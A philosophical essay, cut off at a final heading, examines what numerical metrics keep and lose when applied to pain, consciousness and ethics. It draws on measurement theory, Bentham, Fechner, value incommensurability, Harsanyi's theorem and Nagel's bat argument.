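# Turning Consciousness and Ethics into Numbers: What Metrics Lose and Whether Other Symbols Can Keep It

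## What it means to put consciousness or ethics into numbers

People attach numbers to experience and to moral conduct. Nurses ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. Neuroscientists compute indices of the complexity of brain activity to help judge whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. AI developers report what share of a set of moral questions a language model answers correctly. Each of these numbers comes from a metric, a rule that assigns numbers to things so that people can compare or track them. Pain ratings and brain indices are meant to measure phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be in a state. Moral tests concern ethics, which is about what makes an act or a life good or right.

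Critics have long complained that such numbers leave out what matters most, and that anyone who uses them to guide decisions will go wrong. Judging this complaint requires some idea of what a measurement keeps.

### Measurement as a map

You can hold two rigid rods side by side to see which is longer, or join them end to end to make a longer one. Lengths in centimetres are useful because they preserve these relations. If rod *a* is longer than rod *b*, the number for *a* is greater, and the number for the joined rod is the sum of the two. Such an assignment is a structure-preserving map, meaning that relations among the things reappear as relations among the symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the leading mathematical theory of measurement defines measurement as constructing such maps.

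The map is lossy because it gives the same symbol to things that differ. An oak rod and a steel rod of equal length get the same number, which doesn't matter when the map is for length. The choice of numbers is also partly arbitrary. *Against quantitative primitivism* gives an example in which one system assigns two objects the numbers 2.2 and 3, another assigns them 67 and 91.4, and the physical explanation stays the same.

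How arbitrary the numbers are depends on the type of scale. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale only the order is meaningful, so any change that preserves it is allowed. For example, the Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, and the gap between 3 and 4 has no particular meaning. On an interval scale differences are also meaningful, so one may only multiply by a positive number and add a constant (*x* → *ax* + *b*), as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful too, so one may change only the unit (*x* → *ax*).

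We can learn about the things being measured from a statement about their numbers only if the statement stays true under every permitted change of scale. "60 °C is twice as hot as 30 °C" does not stay true. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, and on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the hotter one is only about 10 per cent higher.

A pain rated 8 is twice as bad as a pain rated 4 only if the 0 to 10 rating is a ratio scale, and the evidence is against that. *Numeric rating scale for pain* (2023) analysed reports from 346,892 adults who had rated their worst pain, their least pain and their pain on movement after surgery. It fitted four statistical models of how an underlying intensity turns into a chosen number. In the best-fitting model, the ratings were in the right order, but they covered ranges of different widths, and some categories overlapped, particularly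 among the higher ratings. These widths are measured on the model's own scale, so the finding depends on the model, but it still gives good reason to treat the rating as ordinal. We can then say little more than that an 8 is worse than a 4; a fall from 8 to 6 need not bring the same relief as a fall from 4 to 2. Comparisons between people are even less reliable, because one patient's 3 may be another's 2 or 4, as *Describing variability of intensively collected longitudinal ordinal data with latent spline models* points out.

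The fault may lie in the format of the question, though, rather than in pain. In *How should we use the visual analogue scale (VAS) in rehabilitation outcomes?*, Price, Staud and Robinson defend a different instrument, a line on which the patient marks a point. They cite five studies in which people also judged how many times worse one pain was than another, and these judgements agreed with their marks on at least one version of the line. In one experiment of this type, *The validation of visual analogue scales as ratio scale measures* (1983), chronic pain patients and healthy volunteers rated five-second pulses of heat on the forearm, at six temperatures from 43 to 51 °C. The ratings rose as a power of the stimulus, and the curves predicted the ratios that people estimated separately. Price and colleagues were answering Kersten and colleagues, who held that both formats are only ordinal.

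I would still call that dispute open, because the experiment shows only that two kinds of report are consistent with each other, which is a weaker result than showing that the feeling itself comes in ratios.

A single pain number also merges the intensity of the sensation with its unpleasantness. In the 1983 results, the two grew at different rates as the heat rose, with an exponent of 2.1 for intensity and 3.8 for unpleasantness.

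A count of correct answers on a moral test has a true zero and equal units, so 80 correct answers are twice 40. But a system that scores 80 is not necessarily twice as ethical as one that scores 40, or more ethical at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes an instrument's reading, such as the marks on a questionnaire, from a measurement result, which is a claim about the thing being measured. Inferring the result from the reading requires assumptions that must be defended. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure captures the concept it is named after.

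### From Plato to Fechner

The hope of measuring value is at least as old as Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Socrates examines a common excuse, that someone knew what was best but was overcome by pleasure. If pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, the excuse amounts to saying that the person was overcome by good, which can only mean that they accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good. Socrates argues that people make this mistake because near pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as near objects do, and that an "art of measurement" would correct the illusion. The modern complaint is the opposite, that measurement distorts value and unaided judgement is needed to correct it.

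The argument depends on the premise that pleasures and pains differ only in amount. Protagoras at first objects that some pleasant things are not good, and scholars still dispute whether Plato accepted the premise. Josh Wilburn attributes the premise to Protagoras and to ordinary people, and reads the dialogue as an attempt to undermine Protagoras. Socrates also postpones explaining what the measuring art is.

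Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows. Conclusions in ethics hold only for the most part, he argues, because good things vary in their effects. Wealth has ruined some people and courage has ruined others. This limits how precise moral claims can be, but it still allows a rough ordering of better and worse.

Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up pleasures and pains, which requires much more than putting them in order. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* lists seven circumstances that determine the value of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (its chance of leading to more of the same), purity (its chance of not leading to the opposite) and extent (the number of people it affects). To judge an act, one adds up the pleasures and the pains for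 each person affected, takes the balance for each, and adds the balances together. Bentham counts nearness as part of the value, whereas Socrates treated it as a source of illusion.

Bentham's procedure needs a scale with a true zero. Suppose an act brings three pleasures and one pain. Adding 10 to every value, which an interval scale permits, would shift the balance by 20 and could make a bad act count as good. The procedure also needs a unit that is the same for pleasure and pain and for every person, but Bentham gives no such unit in the chapter. He did not expect people to run the full procedure before every moral judgement, but he wanted them to keep it in mind and come as near to it as they could.

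In 1860, Gustav Fechner tried to define a unit of sensation. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (2024) reconstructs his reasoning. Ernst Heinrich Weber had found that the smallest change a person can notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus already present (Δ*R*/*R* = *c*). If the fraction were a tenth, a 100-gram weight would have to grow to 110 grams before anyone noticed, then to 121, then to about 133. Fechner took each just noticeable difference as one unit of sensation. Equal steps in sensation then correspond to equal ratios in the stimulus, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus (*E* = *z* log *R*).

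Fechner assumed, without independent evidence, that all just noticeable differences are equal and that one can add them up. Critics soon objected that feelings may not be quantities at all. Stevens later asked people to judge when one sound was twice as loud as another, and found that Fechner's units were not equal. A power law eventually replaced the logarithm, but the aim of measuring sensation remained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* quotes Lord Kelvin's view that knowledge without numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind".

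### Three things called reduction

Critics often call such numbers reductive, a word with more than one meaning. It can mean that one thing is identical to another, as in the claim that pain is nothing but a certain activity in the nervous system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* traces an influential version of this idea to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, for whom one thing reduces to another only if it does not exist "over and above" the other. Reduction can also mean explanation. Ernest Nagel held that science will have explained headaches once it has found the detailed physical, chemical and physiological conditions in which they occur. Most people who hold such views do not deny that the thing they reduce exists, because if thoughts are brain states and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too.

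Substitution, unlike identity or explanation, involves a score. A number stands in for a thing, either in a file or in somebody's mind. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) examines an extreme form that accounting researchers call surrogation, in which managers lose sight of the strategy behind a set of performance measures and act as though the measures were the strategy. In the study, managers who had helped choose the strategy did this less.

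The dispute over metrics is about substituting a number for consciousness or ethics, which requires no theory of what minds or values are. Someone who believes the mind is not physical can still fill in a pain chart, and a materialist can think the chart worthless. Even proof that consciousness is brain activity would not show that any particular consciousness score is a good one.

### Four claims and a thermometer

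The complaint against substitution contains four claims, and they need different evidence:

1. Omission: a metric leaves something out.
2. Essence: what it leaves out is what makes the thing the thing it is. For an experience, that is how it feels; for ethics, it is what makes an act or life good or right.
3. Optimisation: a system that searches for whatever raises the number will miss the point.
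4. Support: the metric should therefore only support human practice and never replace it.

The omission claim is true of every measurement, since even measuring a rod's length omits what the rod is made of. The essence claim does not follow, though people often infer it, and the thermometer shows why. *Making Sense of Temperature in Early Psychophysics* (Christensen, 2014) recounts Weber's 1846 contrast between a thermometer, which registers the heat of its mercury, and the body, which registers changes from its own zero point, the temperature of the skin. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand fresh from the snow and cool to a hand fresh from a hot bath. The thermometer gives the same reading in both cases and omits felt warmth entirely.

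Thermometers still measure temperature well, though making them do so took work. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* retells the story from Hasok Chang's history of the subject. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water could disagree in between, and deciding which was right seemed to require a thermometer that was already trustworthy. Henri Victor Regnault, a nineteenth-century experimentalist, instead tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another, without relying on how warm anything felt. Mercury thermometers made with different glass diverged by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers with different densities of air stayed within about 0.3 °C of one another.

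A measure can leave out something vivid and still measure what it is meant to measure. Physicists could set aside how warmth feels because temperature and the feeling of warmth are different things. Pain scores may not be like thermometers in this respect. Pain is itself a feeling, so a critic can say that the scores leave out the essential part. That may well be right, but showing it takes an argument about pain, beyond the fact that the scores leave something out.

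The optimisation claim can be true even where the essence claim is false. A child who wants a day off school can hold the thermometer against a lamp. The thermometer correctly shows the temperature of its own bulb, but the child has no fever. The reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about, and it stopped indicating fever when the child had a reason to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

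The "therefore" in the support claim is doubtful. A metric with serious gaps may still do better than tired or biased people who judge without it, as Socrates thought measurement would when people compare near and distant pleasures, but it may also do worse. To find out, one has to compare how well people judge with the metric and without it, and perhaps how well the metric does alone.

### Grace's challenge

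Katja Grace's *Why is reductionism rude?* (2010), a post on the blog Meteuphoric, disputes the idea that quantification destroys important aspects of things, especially human ones. Grace finds this idea behind the various reasons people give for disliking being referred to by number, becoming a statistic, attempts to measure art or relationships, and public rankings of school test scores. Grace calls the idea odd, because measuring one aspect of something does not remove the aspects left unmeasured, and adds that "refusing to measure what you can is a strange solution" for someone who worries about missing information.

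Grace conjectures two other reasons for the dislike of explicit numbers. Numbers may make it harder for people to reach the conclusions they prefer while praising values they seldom act on, though Grace says hypocrisy alone cannot explain so broad an aversion. Or people may think about important social matters in stories and unimportant ones in systems, and so take the use of a number as a sign that the matter is unimportant. Even if either conjecture is correct, it explains why people object without showing that they are wrong to. A reader, Adam Ozimek, offered an explanation less flattering to those who favour numbers, suggesting that people mind a number more from a government than from a neighbour because they fear oversimplified decisions by those with power over them.

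The challenge doesn't depend on the psychology. If a nurse writes down a 7 and the patient's own account of the pain is still available, the critic has to explain what harm the 7 does. Ozimek's remark suggests one answer: someone may pass on the number without the account, so that a doctor on another ward sees only the 7 and bases a decision on it. The number may also mislead, as when a hospital averages ordinal ratings as though the steps between them were equal. Both answers are checkable claims about how people use numbers. A critic who thinks the harm remains even when everyone uses the number carefully has to defend a harder claim, that nobody can measure the intensity of a pain separately from the rest of it.

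## Arguments on whether moral values fit on one scale

A critic can accept separate scores for autonomy, comfort and honesty but deny that they can be combined into one. If moral values do not fit on a single scale, a single number for an act or a policy will misrepresent it, however carefully people use the number. Mathematicians have proved that some rankings cannot be represented by giving each option a single number. The remaining dispute is whether moral rankings are among them.

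### What one number per option requires

If each option gets a number, and a higher number always means a better option, then the ranking of options must be complete and transitive, as the ordering of numbers is. Complete means that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*.

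A finite list of options needs no further conditions to fit on one scale. We can sort the options from worst to best and number them from 1 upwards, giving tied options the same number. An infinite list needs no further conditions either, if its members can be counted off one by one. Dean proves this in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes for economists, by taking the options in turn and giving each a number that fits among those already in use. Such a number is always available because there is another number between any two.

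A single scale can have too few numbers to rank every option when two values vary continuously and one has absolute priority over the other. The philosopher James Griffin calls such priority "trumping", which means that any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. Economists call the resulting order lexical, because dictionaries order words by their second letter only when the first letters match. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that real numbers cannot represent a lexical order over two continuous values. Dean's short proof assumes that they can and derives a contradiction. Write each option as (*a*, *c*), where *a* is an amount of autonomy, *c* is an amount of comfort, and autonomy has priority. Let *u* be the number the option receives.

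1. For every amount *a*, the option (*a*, 2) is better than (*a*, 1), so *u*(*a*, 2) is greater than *u*(*a*, 1). The gap between these two numbers is an interval on the number line.
2. If *b* is greater than *a*, then (*b*, 1) is better than (*a*, 2), however small the difference. The interval for *b* therefore lies wholly above the interval for *a*, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. Since the intervals do not overlap, each contains a different one.
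4. There would then be a separate fraction for every real number *a*. But one can list the fractions one by one, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include all the real numbers. So *u* cannot exist.

A complete and transitive ranking can be represented by real numbers exactly when it has a "countable order-dense subset". Roughly, this condition means that a countable list of benchmark options is enough to separate any two options when one is better than the other. Mandler (2020) credits the result to Garrett Birkhoff and Debreu in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*.

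The obstacle disappears if people score autonomy (*a*) and comfort (*c*) in whole points from 0 to 10. Only 121 combinations are then possible, and the formula 11*a* + *c* ranks them all with autonomy strictly first. The formula fails if comfort scores can go above 10. With a maximum of 20, an option with 7 for autonomy and 20 for comfort would get 97 and rank above an option with 8 for autonomy and 0 for comfort, which would get 88.

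In the continuous case, one real number per option cannot represent the ranking, but two numbers can, if autonomy is compared first and comfort is used only to break ties. Rizza shows that a single number also works in a larger number system, one that includes quantities greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary fraction.

The proof gives no reason to believe that any moral value has absolute priority. If avoiding violations of autonomy had absolute priority over comfort, a hospital would have to give up all its patients' comfort to make one violation very slightly less likely, which few people would accept. A defender could limit the priority to violations that are certain or deliberate, but would then have to say how much certainty is enough.

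### Two plans and a small improvement

Critics more often challenge completeness, the assumption that for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too.

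The same structure arises in medical and social care. Suppose an elderly woman can stay at home under plan A, which scores 8 for autonomy and 4 for comfort, or move to a care home under plan B, which scores 5 and 8. Her family judges that neither plan is better overall. Adding a better mattress at home turns plan A into A+, which scores 8 and 5. A+ is clearly better than A, but the family still doesn't think it is better than B. If A and B had been equally good, anything better than A would also have been better than B. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) calls this the Small Improvement Argument. Its conclusion rules out giving each plan a single number for its overall value, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

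The argument relies on transitivity. Someone could reject transitivity, keep completeness, and say that A equals B and B equals A+, but A+ is better than A. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (Raleigh, 2023) objects that the argument cannot refute completeness for anyone who lacks a separate reason to trust transitivity more. Most people in this debate do trust transitivity more, but either way a single number cannot represent all of the family's judgements.

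To see the conflict more easily, let *w* be the weight on autonomy and 1 − *w* the weight on comfort. Plan A then totals 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 4 + 4*w*. Plan B totals 8 − 3*w*, and A+ totals 5 + 3*w*. A and B have equal totals when 4 + 4*w* = 8 − 3*w*, so *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57. A+ and B have equal totals when *w* = 0.5.

| Weight on autonomy | Plan A | Plan B | Plan A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.60 | 6.80 | 6.20 |
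| 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| 0.57 (4/7) | 6.29 | 6.29 | 6.71 |
| 0.70 | 6.80 | 5.90 | 7.10 |

Suppose the family considers any weight from 0.4 to 0.7 reasonable, and calls one plan better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. Then A+ is better than A, and B is neither better nor worse than either, as the family judged.

The set of weights shows that A+ beats A at every weight in the range, while the order of B and A reverses by a weight of 0.6. A single weight of 0.55 would have lost that information, giving only totals of 6.65 for A+, 6.35 for B and 6.20 for A. The method is also very general. Mandler cites earlier work showing that every transitive ranking, complete or not, can be represented by some family of numerical functions, provided that one option counts as at least as good as another only when every function in the family agrees.

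However, the set settles only one of the three comparisons. Leaving the other two open can also lead people to a worse plan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains with a version of Raz's careers. If the family may choose either of two unranked plans, it may swap A+ for B and later swap B for A, ending up with a plan that is worse than A+ at every weight. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, answers that someone who chose B over A+ has in effect already rejected A, and should stick to that unless they disown the earlier choice. That seems right, but it means that people who use a set of weights have to remember what they turned down, unlike people who use a single number.

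Sets do better with a puzzle about risk from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Let B+ be plan B with one more point of comfort. One policy gives A+ if a coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails, while another gives B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, the set does not rank the two outcomes. But the first policy's average is higher by 1 − *w* at every weight, so the set ranks the first policy above the second.

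Someone still has to choose precise numbers for the limits of the range. If the range began at 0.55 instead of 0.4, A+ would beat B. If it ran from 0 to 1, one option would hardly ever count as better than another unless it scored at least as high on both autonomy and comfort. The weights also depend on the units. If the family doubled every comfort score, A and B would tie at a weight of 8/11 instead of 4/7. A weight is therefore an exchange rate between points of autonomy and points of comfort, and it has no stable meaning if the points are only ordinal, as pain ratings seem to be.

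### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

One reply is that one weighting is correct and the family does not know which. Forrester's *Epistemicism and Commensurability* defends this view, holding that all goods are commensurable and that some seem otherwise only because of our ignorance. Chang answers with cases in which nothing relevant seems unknown. In one, a person choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache is the authority on which hurts more to them. They may judge that neither is less painful and that the two are not equally painful. But a person who is the authority on how each pain feels at a given moment may not be the authority on how a week of one compares with a year of the other, because that also depends on how much duration counts. I don't think the example rules out ignorance, but it does show that more facts about the pains might not help.

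Other philosophers think vague language makes some things seem impossible to compare. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) consider the claim that neither George Carlin nor Richard Pryor was the funnier comedian and that they were not equally funny. They compare it to saying that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald. In their view, people who talk this way mean only that no answer is definitely right.

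Dorr and colleagues also argue directly for completeness, from the principle that a good thing is always better than a thing that is not good. Suppose A+ is a good plan and A falls just short of good. If B is good, it is better than A. If B is not good, it is worse than A+. Either way, B is better or worse than one of them, contrary to the family's judgement. A defender of incomparability can say that the boundary of "good" never falls between two such plans. But the boundaries of "very good" and "extremely good" could never fall between two such plans either. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to this argument and maintain that some things may be incomparable in value.

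Chang argues that the options in a hard choice are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, parity, besides better, worse and equal. When one option is better, the difference has a size and favours one side. When they are equal, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither side, as when two desserts are about as delicious in very different ways. To show that such things are comparable, Chang takes the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo and imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and one small step should not turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning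 relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". It does resemble the old argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, which implies that a heap can have no grains.

The set of weightings cannot settle this dispute, because each side can interpret it to fit its own view. For those who blame vagueness, each weighting is one way to make "better" precise. In the example, B beats A at weights below 4/7 and A+ beats B at weights above 1/2, so at least one of these is true at every weight, as Dorr and colleagues' argument requires. For the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, two options are on a par when reason permits a preference for either, so each weighting can stand for one permissible preference. On Forrester's view, one of the weightings would be correct. The choice of view affects what the family should do next. If one weighting is correct, more thought might reveal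 it, but if the plans are on a par, the family is free to commit to either.

Raz thought that some comparisons damage what they compare. People feel indignant when offered money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz explains that refusing to put companionship and money on one scale is part of being capable of companionship. Someone willing to compare them might live well in other ways but would lack that capacity. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. Raz's point is still relevant to the claim that metrics miss the essence of ethics, because it describes a case where pricing something partly destroys it. But it covers relationships like marriage, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a hospital comparing two mattresses.

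### Whether moral judgement follows any formula

Some philosophers hold that no formula could capture good moral judgement, even one with several numbers or a range of weights. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully someone writes down rules of conduct, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. On his view, a virtuous person sees what a situation calls for, and this can silence competing considerations rather than outweigh them. If a friend needs comforting tonight, the attractions of a party count for nothing.

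McDowell expected the objection that judgement without rules could not be consistent, and answered it with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to add 2. The pupil's past answers fit many continuations, and no formula can guarantee the right one unless the pupil shares our sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic relies on this shared sense, ethics can too. This is a good defence of judgement without rules, but it does not show that ethics has no rules, since adding 2 has one. To argue that ethics has none, McDowell relies on Aristotle's view that moral generalisations hold only for the most part, and on the failure of the rules people have tried.

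Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) argues that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. Likewise, comfort that comes from a sedative the patient never agreed to may count against a care plan. If Dancy is right, no fixed weight on comfort, or fixed range of weights, will suit every patient. A formula can handle this by letting the weight vary with consent, but Dancy can reply that the list of such conditions has no end.

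Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a difficulty for this reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn words such as "cruel" from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, so the cases must share a pattern that people can pick up. The pattern may still be too complicated for anyone to write down, which would make a short formula unreliable but wouldn't show that no formula exists.

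Martha Nussbaum's essay *The Discernment of Perception* separates several ideas that critics tend to treat as one, including the idea that the options in each choice differ only in the amount of some common value, and the idea that this value is the same in all choices. Nussbaum rejects both, and also argues that emotion and imagination help people notice what matters in a particular situation. For example, a nurse may notice that a patient who says she is comfortable is afraid of being a burden. If nobody notices this before scoring, the comfort score will be wrong whatever the weights are. I find this the most useful part of the uncodifiability objection because it identifies work that people must do before a metric can be accurate.

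### Restating any theory as maximising

Other philosophers have tried to show that almost any moral theory amounts to maximising something. This is called consequentialising, and James Dreier gave an early version in 1993. They rank the acts a theory permits above those it forbids, then restate the theory as a rule to choose whatever ranks highest. If the theory forbids me to lie even to prevent five lies by other people, my ranking must place my own lie below their five, so different people need different rankings.

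Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) describes a case that shows one limit of the recipe. Two children are about to be crushed, and you can save them only by letting your arms be crushed instead. Many people think you may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, and that you may save both, but that it would be wrong to save only one when saving both would require no greater sacrifice. If you could save only one child, at the same sacrifice, doing nothing and saving that child would both be permissible, so they would need equal numbers. But when you can save both, doing nothing is permissible and saving just one is not, so doing nothing would need the higher number. No fixed number for each act fits both verdicts. Treating "saving one when you could have saved both" as a different act solves this, but with enough redescription of this kind, numbers can fit almost any set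 of verdicts.

McDowell could accept all of this. Someone can construct numbers that match a virtuous person's verdicts, but only after the person has reached them, and the numbers give no information about the next case.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued for a stronger claim, that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its value to each person. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if someone's preferences among lotteries meet certain conditions, one can assign numbers, called utilities, to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences meet these conditions, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Society's ranking of lotteries then depends only on each person's average utility. Because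 society also ranks lotteries by average utility, its utility must be a weighted sum, *W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *c*, where *W* is society's utility, each *U* is one person's utility, and *c* is a constant. Further assumptions make the weights positive and equal.

The theorem is valid, but its conditions exclude the structures in dispute. One condition is completeness, the target of the Small Improvement Argument, and another is a form of continuity that rules out absolute priority. In 2015, Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon extended the theorem to incomplete preferences, with sets of utilities and weights replacing single ones. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out that the conditions also leave out a kind of fairness. If Ann and Bob both need the only dose of a medicine, tossing a coin for it seems better than giving it to Ann, but with equal weights the two policies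 have the same total.

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, questioned whether Harsanyi's sum has anything to do with welfare. The utilities represent choices among lotteries, and a cautious person's utilities may rise more slowly than their welfare. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. Two people with welfare of 9 and 1 then have utilities of 3 and 1, while two people with welfare of 4 each have utilities of 2. Harsanyi's equal-weight sum is 4 in both cases, so it treats them as equally good, although total welfare is 10 in the first and 8 in the second. People's choices among lotteries cannot show which numbers measure how well their lives go. Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), replied that we may have no clearer idea of an amount of good than the one these utilities provide. He is proposing what "amount of good" should mean, which Harsanyi's theorem cannot establish.

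Mathematics can therefore show that a single number cannot represent some structures, such as the absolute priority of one continuous value over another, unranked options, and permissions that depend on which alternatives are available. Showing that ethics has any of these structures also requires judgements about cases like the care plans and the two children.

### A scorecard for ethical impact

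Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, propose a practical way to measure how machine-learning applications affect people. They start from the capabilities approach of Nussbaum and Sen, two prominent critics of single scales. This approach judges how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be, in areas such as bodily health and freedom of affiliation. An organisation selects the capabilities that matter in its field, chooses a measure for each, and enters the results on a Human Impact Scorecard, which can hold descriptions as well as numbers.

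In one example, a hospital has to choose between two systems that screen retinal scans for diabetic eye disease. The systems differ in how often they miss the disease and how often they raise false alarms. If one system is better on every line of a scorecard, the hospital can choose that one. Otherwise, it still has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case.

The rate for trading one harm against another need not be exact. Suppose that, per thousand patients, one system misses five fewer cases than another but raises forty more false alarms. It is the better choice on these two measures if missing a case is worse than eight false alarms. Committee members whose estimates of how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case range from 20 to 100 can all support buying that system without agreeing on a number.

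## Arguments on whether any description can hold an experience

A scorecard with more lines or written comments records more than a single number does. Some philosophers and scientists argue that such additions can't help with conscious experience, because every description leaves out how the experience feels. Others think descriptions leave out feelings only in the way that summaries leave out details, so a fuller description leaves out less.

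### The first-person argument

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) holds that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Most bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes. Scientists can learn how a bat's brain works out an object's distance and shape from its echo without learning what sonar is like for the bat. If you imagine yourself with webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic, you learn only what it would be like for you to behave as a bat does.

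Nagel contrasts this with ordinary scientific progress. A Martian who could not see could still understand lightning as an electrical discharge, because there is more to lightning than how it looks to us. Physicists understood lightning better by setting its appearance aside. But an experience may have no nature apart from how it is for the subject who has it. If so, setting aside the subject's point of view would take us further from the experience.

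Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, builds on Nagel to argue that phenomenal consciousness lies outside science altogether. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. Science describes the world from no particular point of view. Any observer, human or not, could in principle check its findings.
2. What an experience is like exists only from the point of view of whoever has it.
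3. A description from no particular point of view cannot capture what exists only from one.
4. Scientific measures are descriptions from no particular point of view, so no such measure can capture what an experience is like.

Love concludes that asking science why feeling accompanies brain activity is a category error. Nagel himself concluded, more modestly, that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, may be true even though nobody yet understands how it could be. In his example, someone who locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly weeks later has reason to think they are the same animal, without any idea how that could be.

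To help people recognise the error, Love suggests replacing "consciousness" with "the meaning of life" in a scientific claim. If the result is obviously absurd, perhaps the original was too. Love tries this on the title of a 2008 paper by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who identifies consciousness with a quantity called integrated information. The title becomes "The Meaning of Life as Integrated Information", which sounds absurd.

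The test also rejects good science. "Anaesthetics remove consciousness" becomes "anaesthetics remove the meaning of life", yet Love regards the study of how experience breaks down under anaesthesia as legitimate. Similarly, "heat is the motion of molecules" becomes "the meaning of life is the motion of molecules". These sentences sound absurd because the meaning of life is a very different kind of thing from heat. Love needs to show whether consciousness is more like heat or more like the meaning of life, but using the test takes the answer for granted.

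The third step is crucial, but its use of "capture" is ambiguous. Capturing an experience could mean conveying what it is like to someone who has never had it, or identifying it with a symbol that differs from those for other experiences. The step is plausible if "capture" means "convey". But a thermometer distinguishes hot from cold without conveying what warmth feels like, and a metric for experience likewise only has to distinguish and compare experiences. The four steps don't show that such a metric is impossible.

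Nagel's account of a point of view also limits the argument. He treats it as a type that similar creatures can share, so one person can often say correctly what another's experience is like. This becomes harder the less alike the two are, and Nagel doubts that a sighted, hearing person can grasp the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth. A nurse who has been in pain can therefore understand a patient's description in a way that a Martian could not.

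### What Love grants

Love's better argument is about calibration, which means checking a measure against cases whose true value is known independently. Tononi's theory implies that a suitably connected power grid could be more conscious than a human brain. To check this, we would need to know whether the grid is conscious, and we can't ask it. Love agrees that pain is an easier case, because a person in pain can at least report it.

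Yet Love accepts a good deal of consciousness research. Researchers look for neural correlates, the patterns of brain activity that accompany conscious experience. To find them, they must know when a person is conscious, and they usually rely on what the person says or does. If such evidence could never show whether an experience is present, they would have found correlates of reports, not of consciousness. Love could accept that, having compared this research to surveys of what people believe the meaning of life is. Such surveys are useful but do not reveal what the meaning of life is.

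Practical decisions are a bigger problem for Love's argument. Some critics have asked whether it stops us from saying that a calculator is not conscious. Love answers that we can say so confidently, by reasoning from analogy with ourselves, from behaviour and from philosophical argument, and that the lack of a scientific measure does not make the conclusion unreliable. Love adds that richer and more flexible behaviour strengthens the analogy with beings we already think are conscious. But any observer can check how something behaves, so if behaviour makes consciousness more or less likely, a measure of behaviour gives some information about consciousness, and the argument goes too far if it implies otherwise.

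Love replies that these ways of reasoning are not scientific. Scientists do often infer what they cannot observe, such as the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Love could respond that a wrong theory of the Sun will eventually make a wrong prediction about something astronomers can observe, whereas a wrong theory of consciousness might never be detected, because a robot might behave exactly as a person does and feel nothing.

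People can directly check only their own experience. They can compare a measure with it, and they have good reason to expect similar results in others with similar brains. The calibration argument is therefore strong against a confident score for a power grid or an unfamiliar kind of machine, but much weaker against a score for human pain.

### Mary and the colour red

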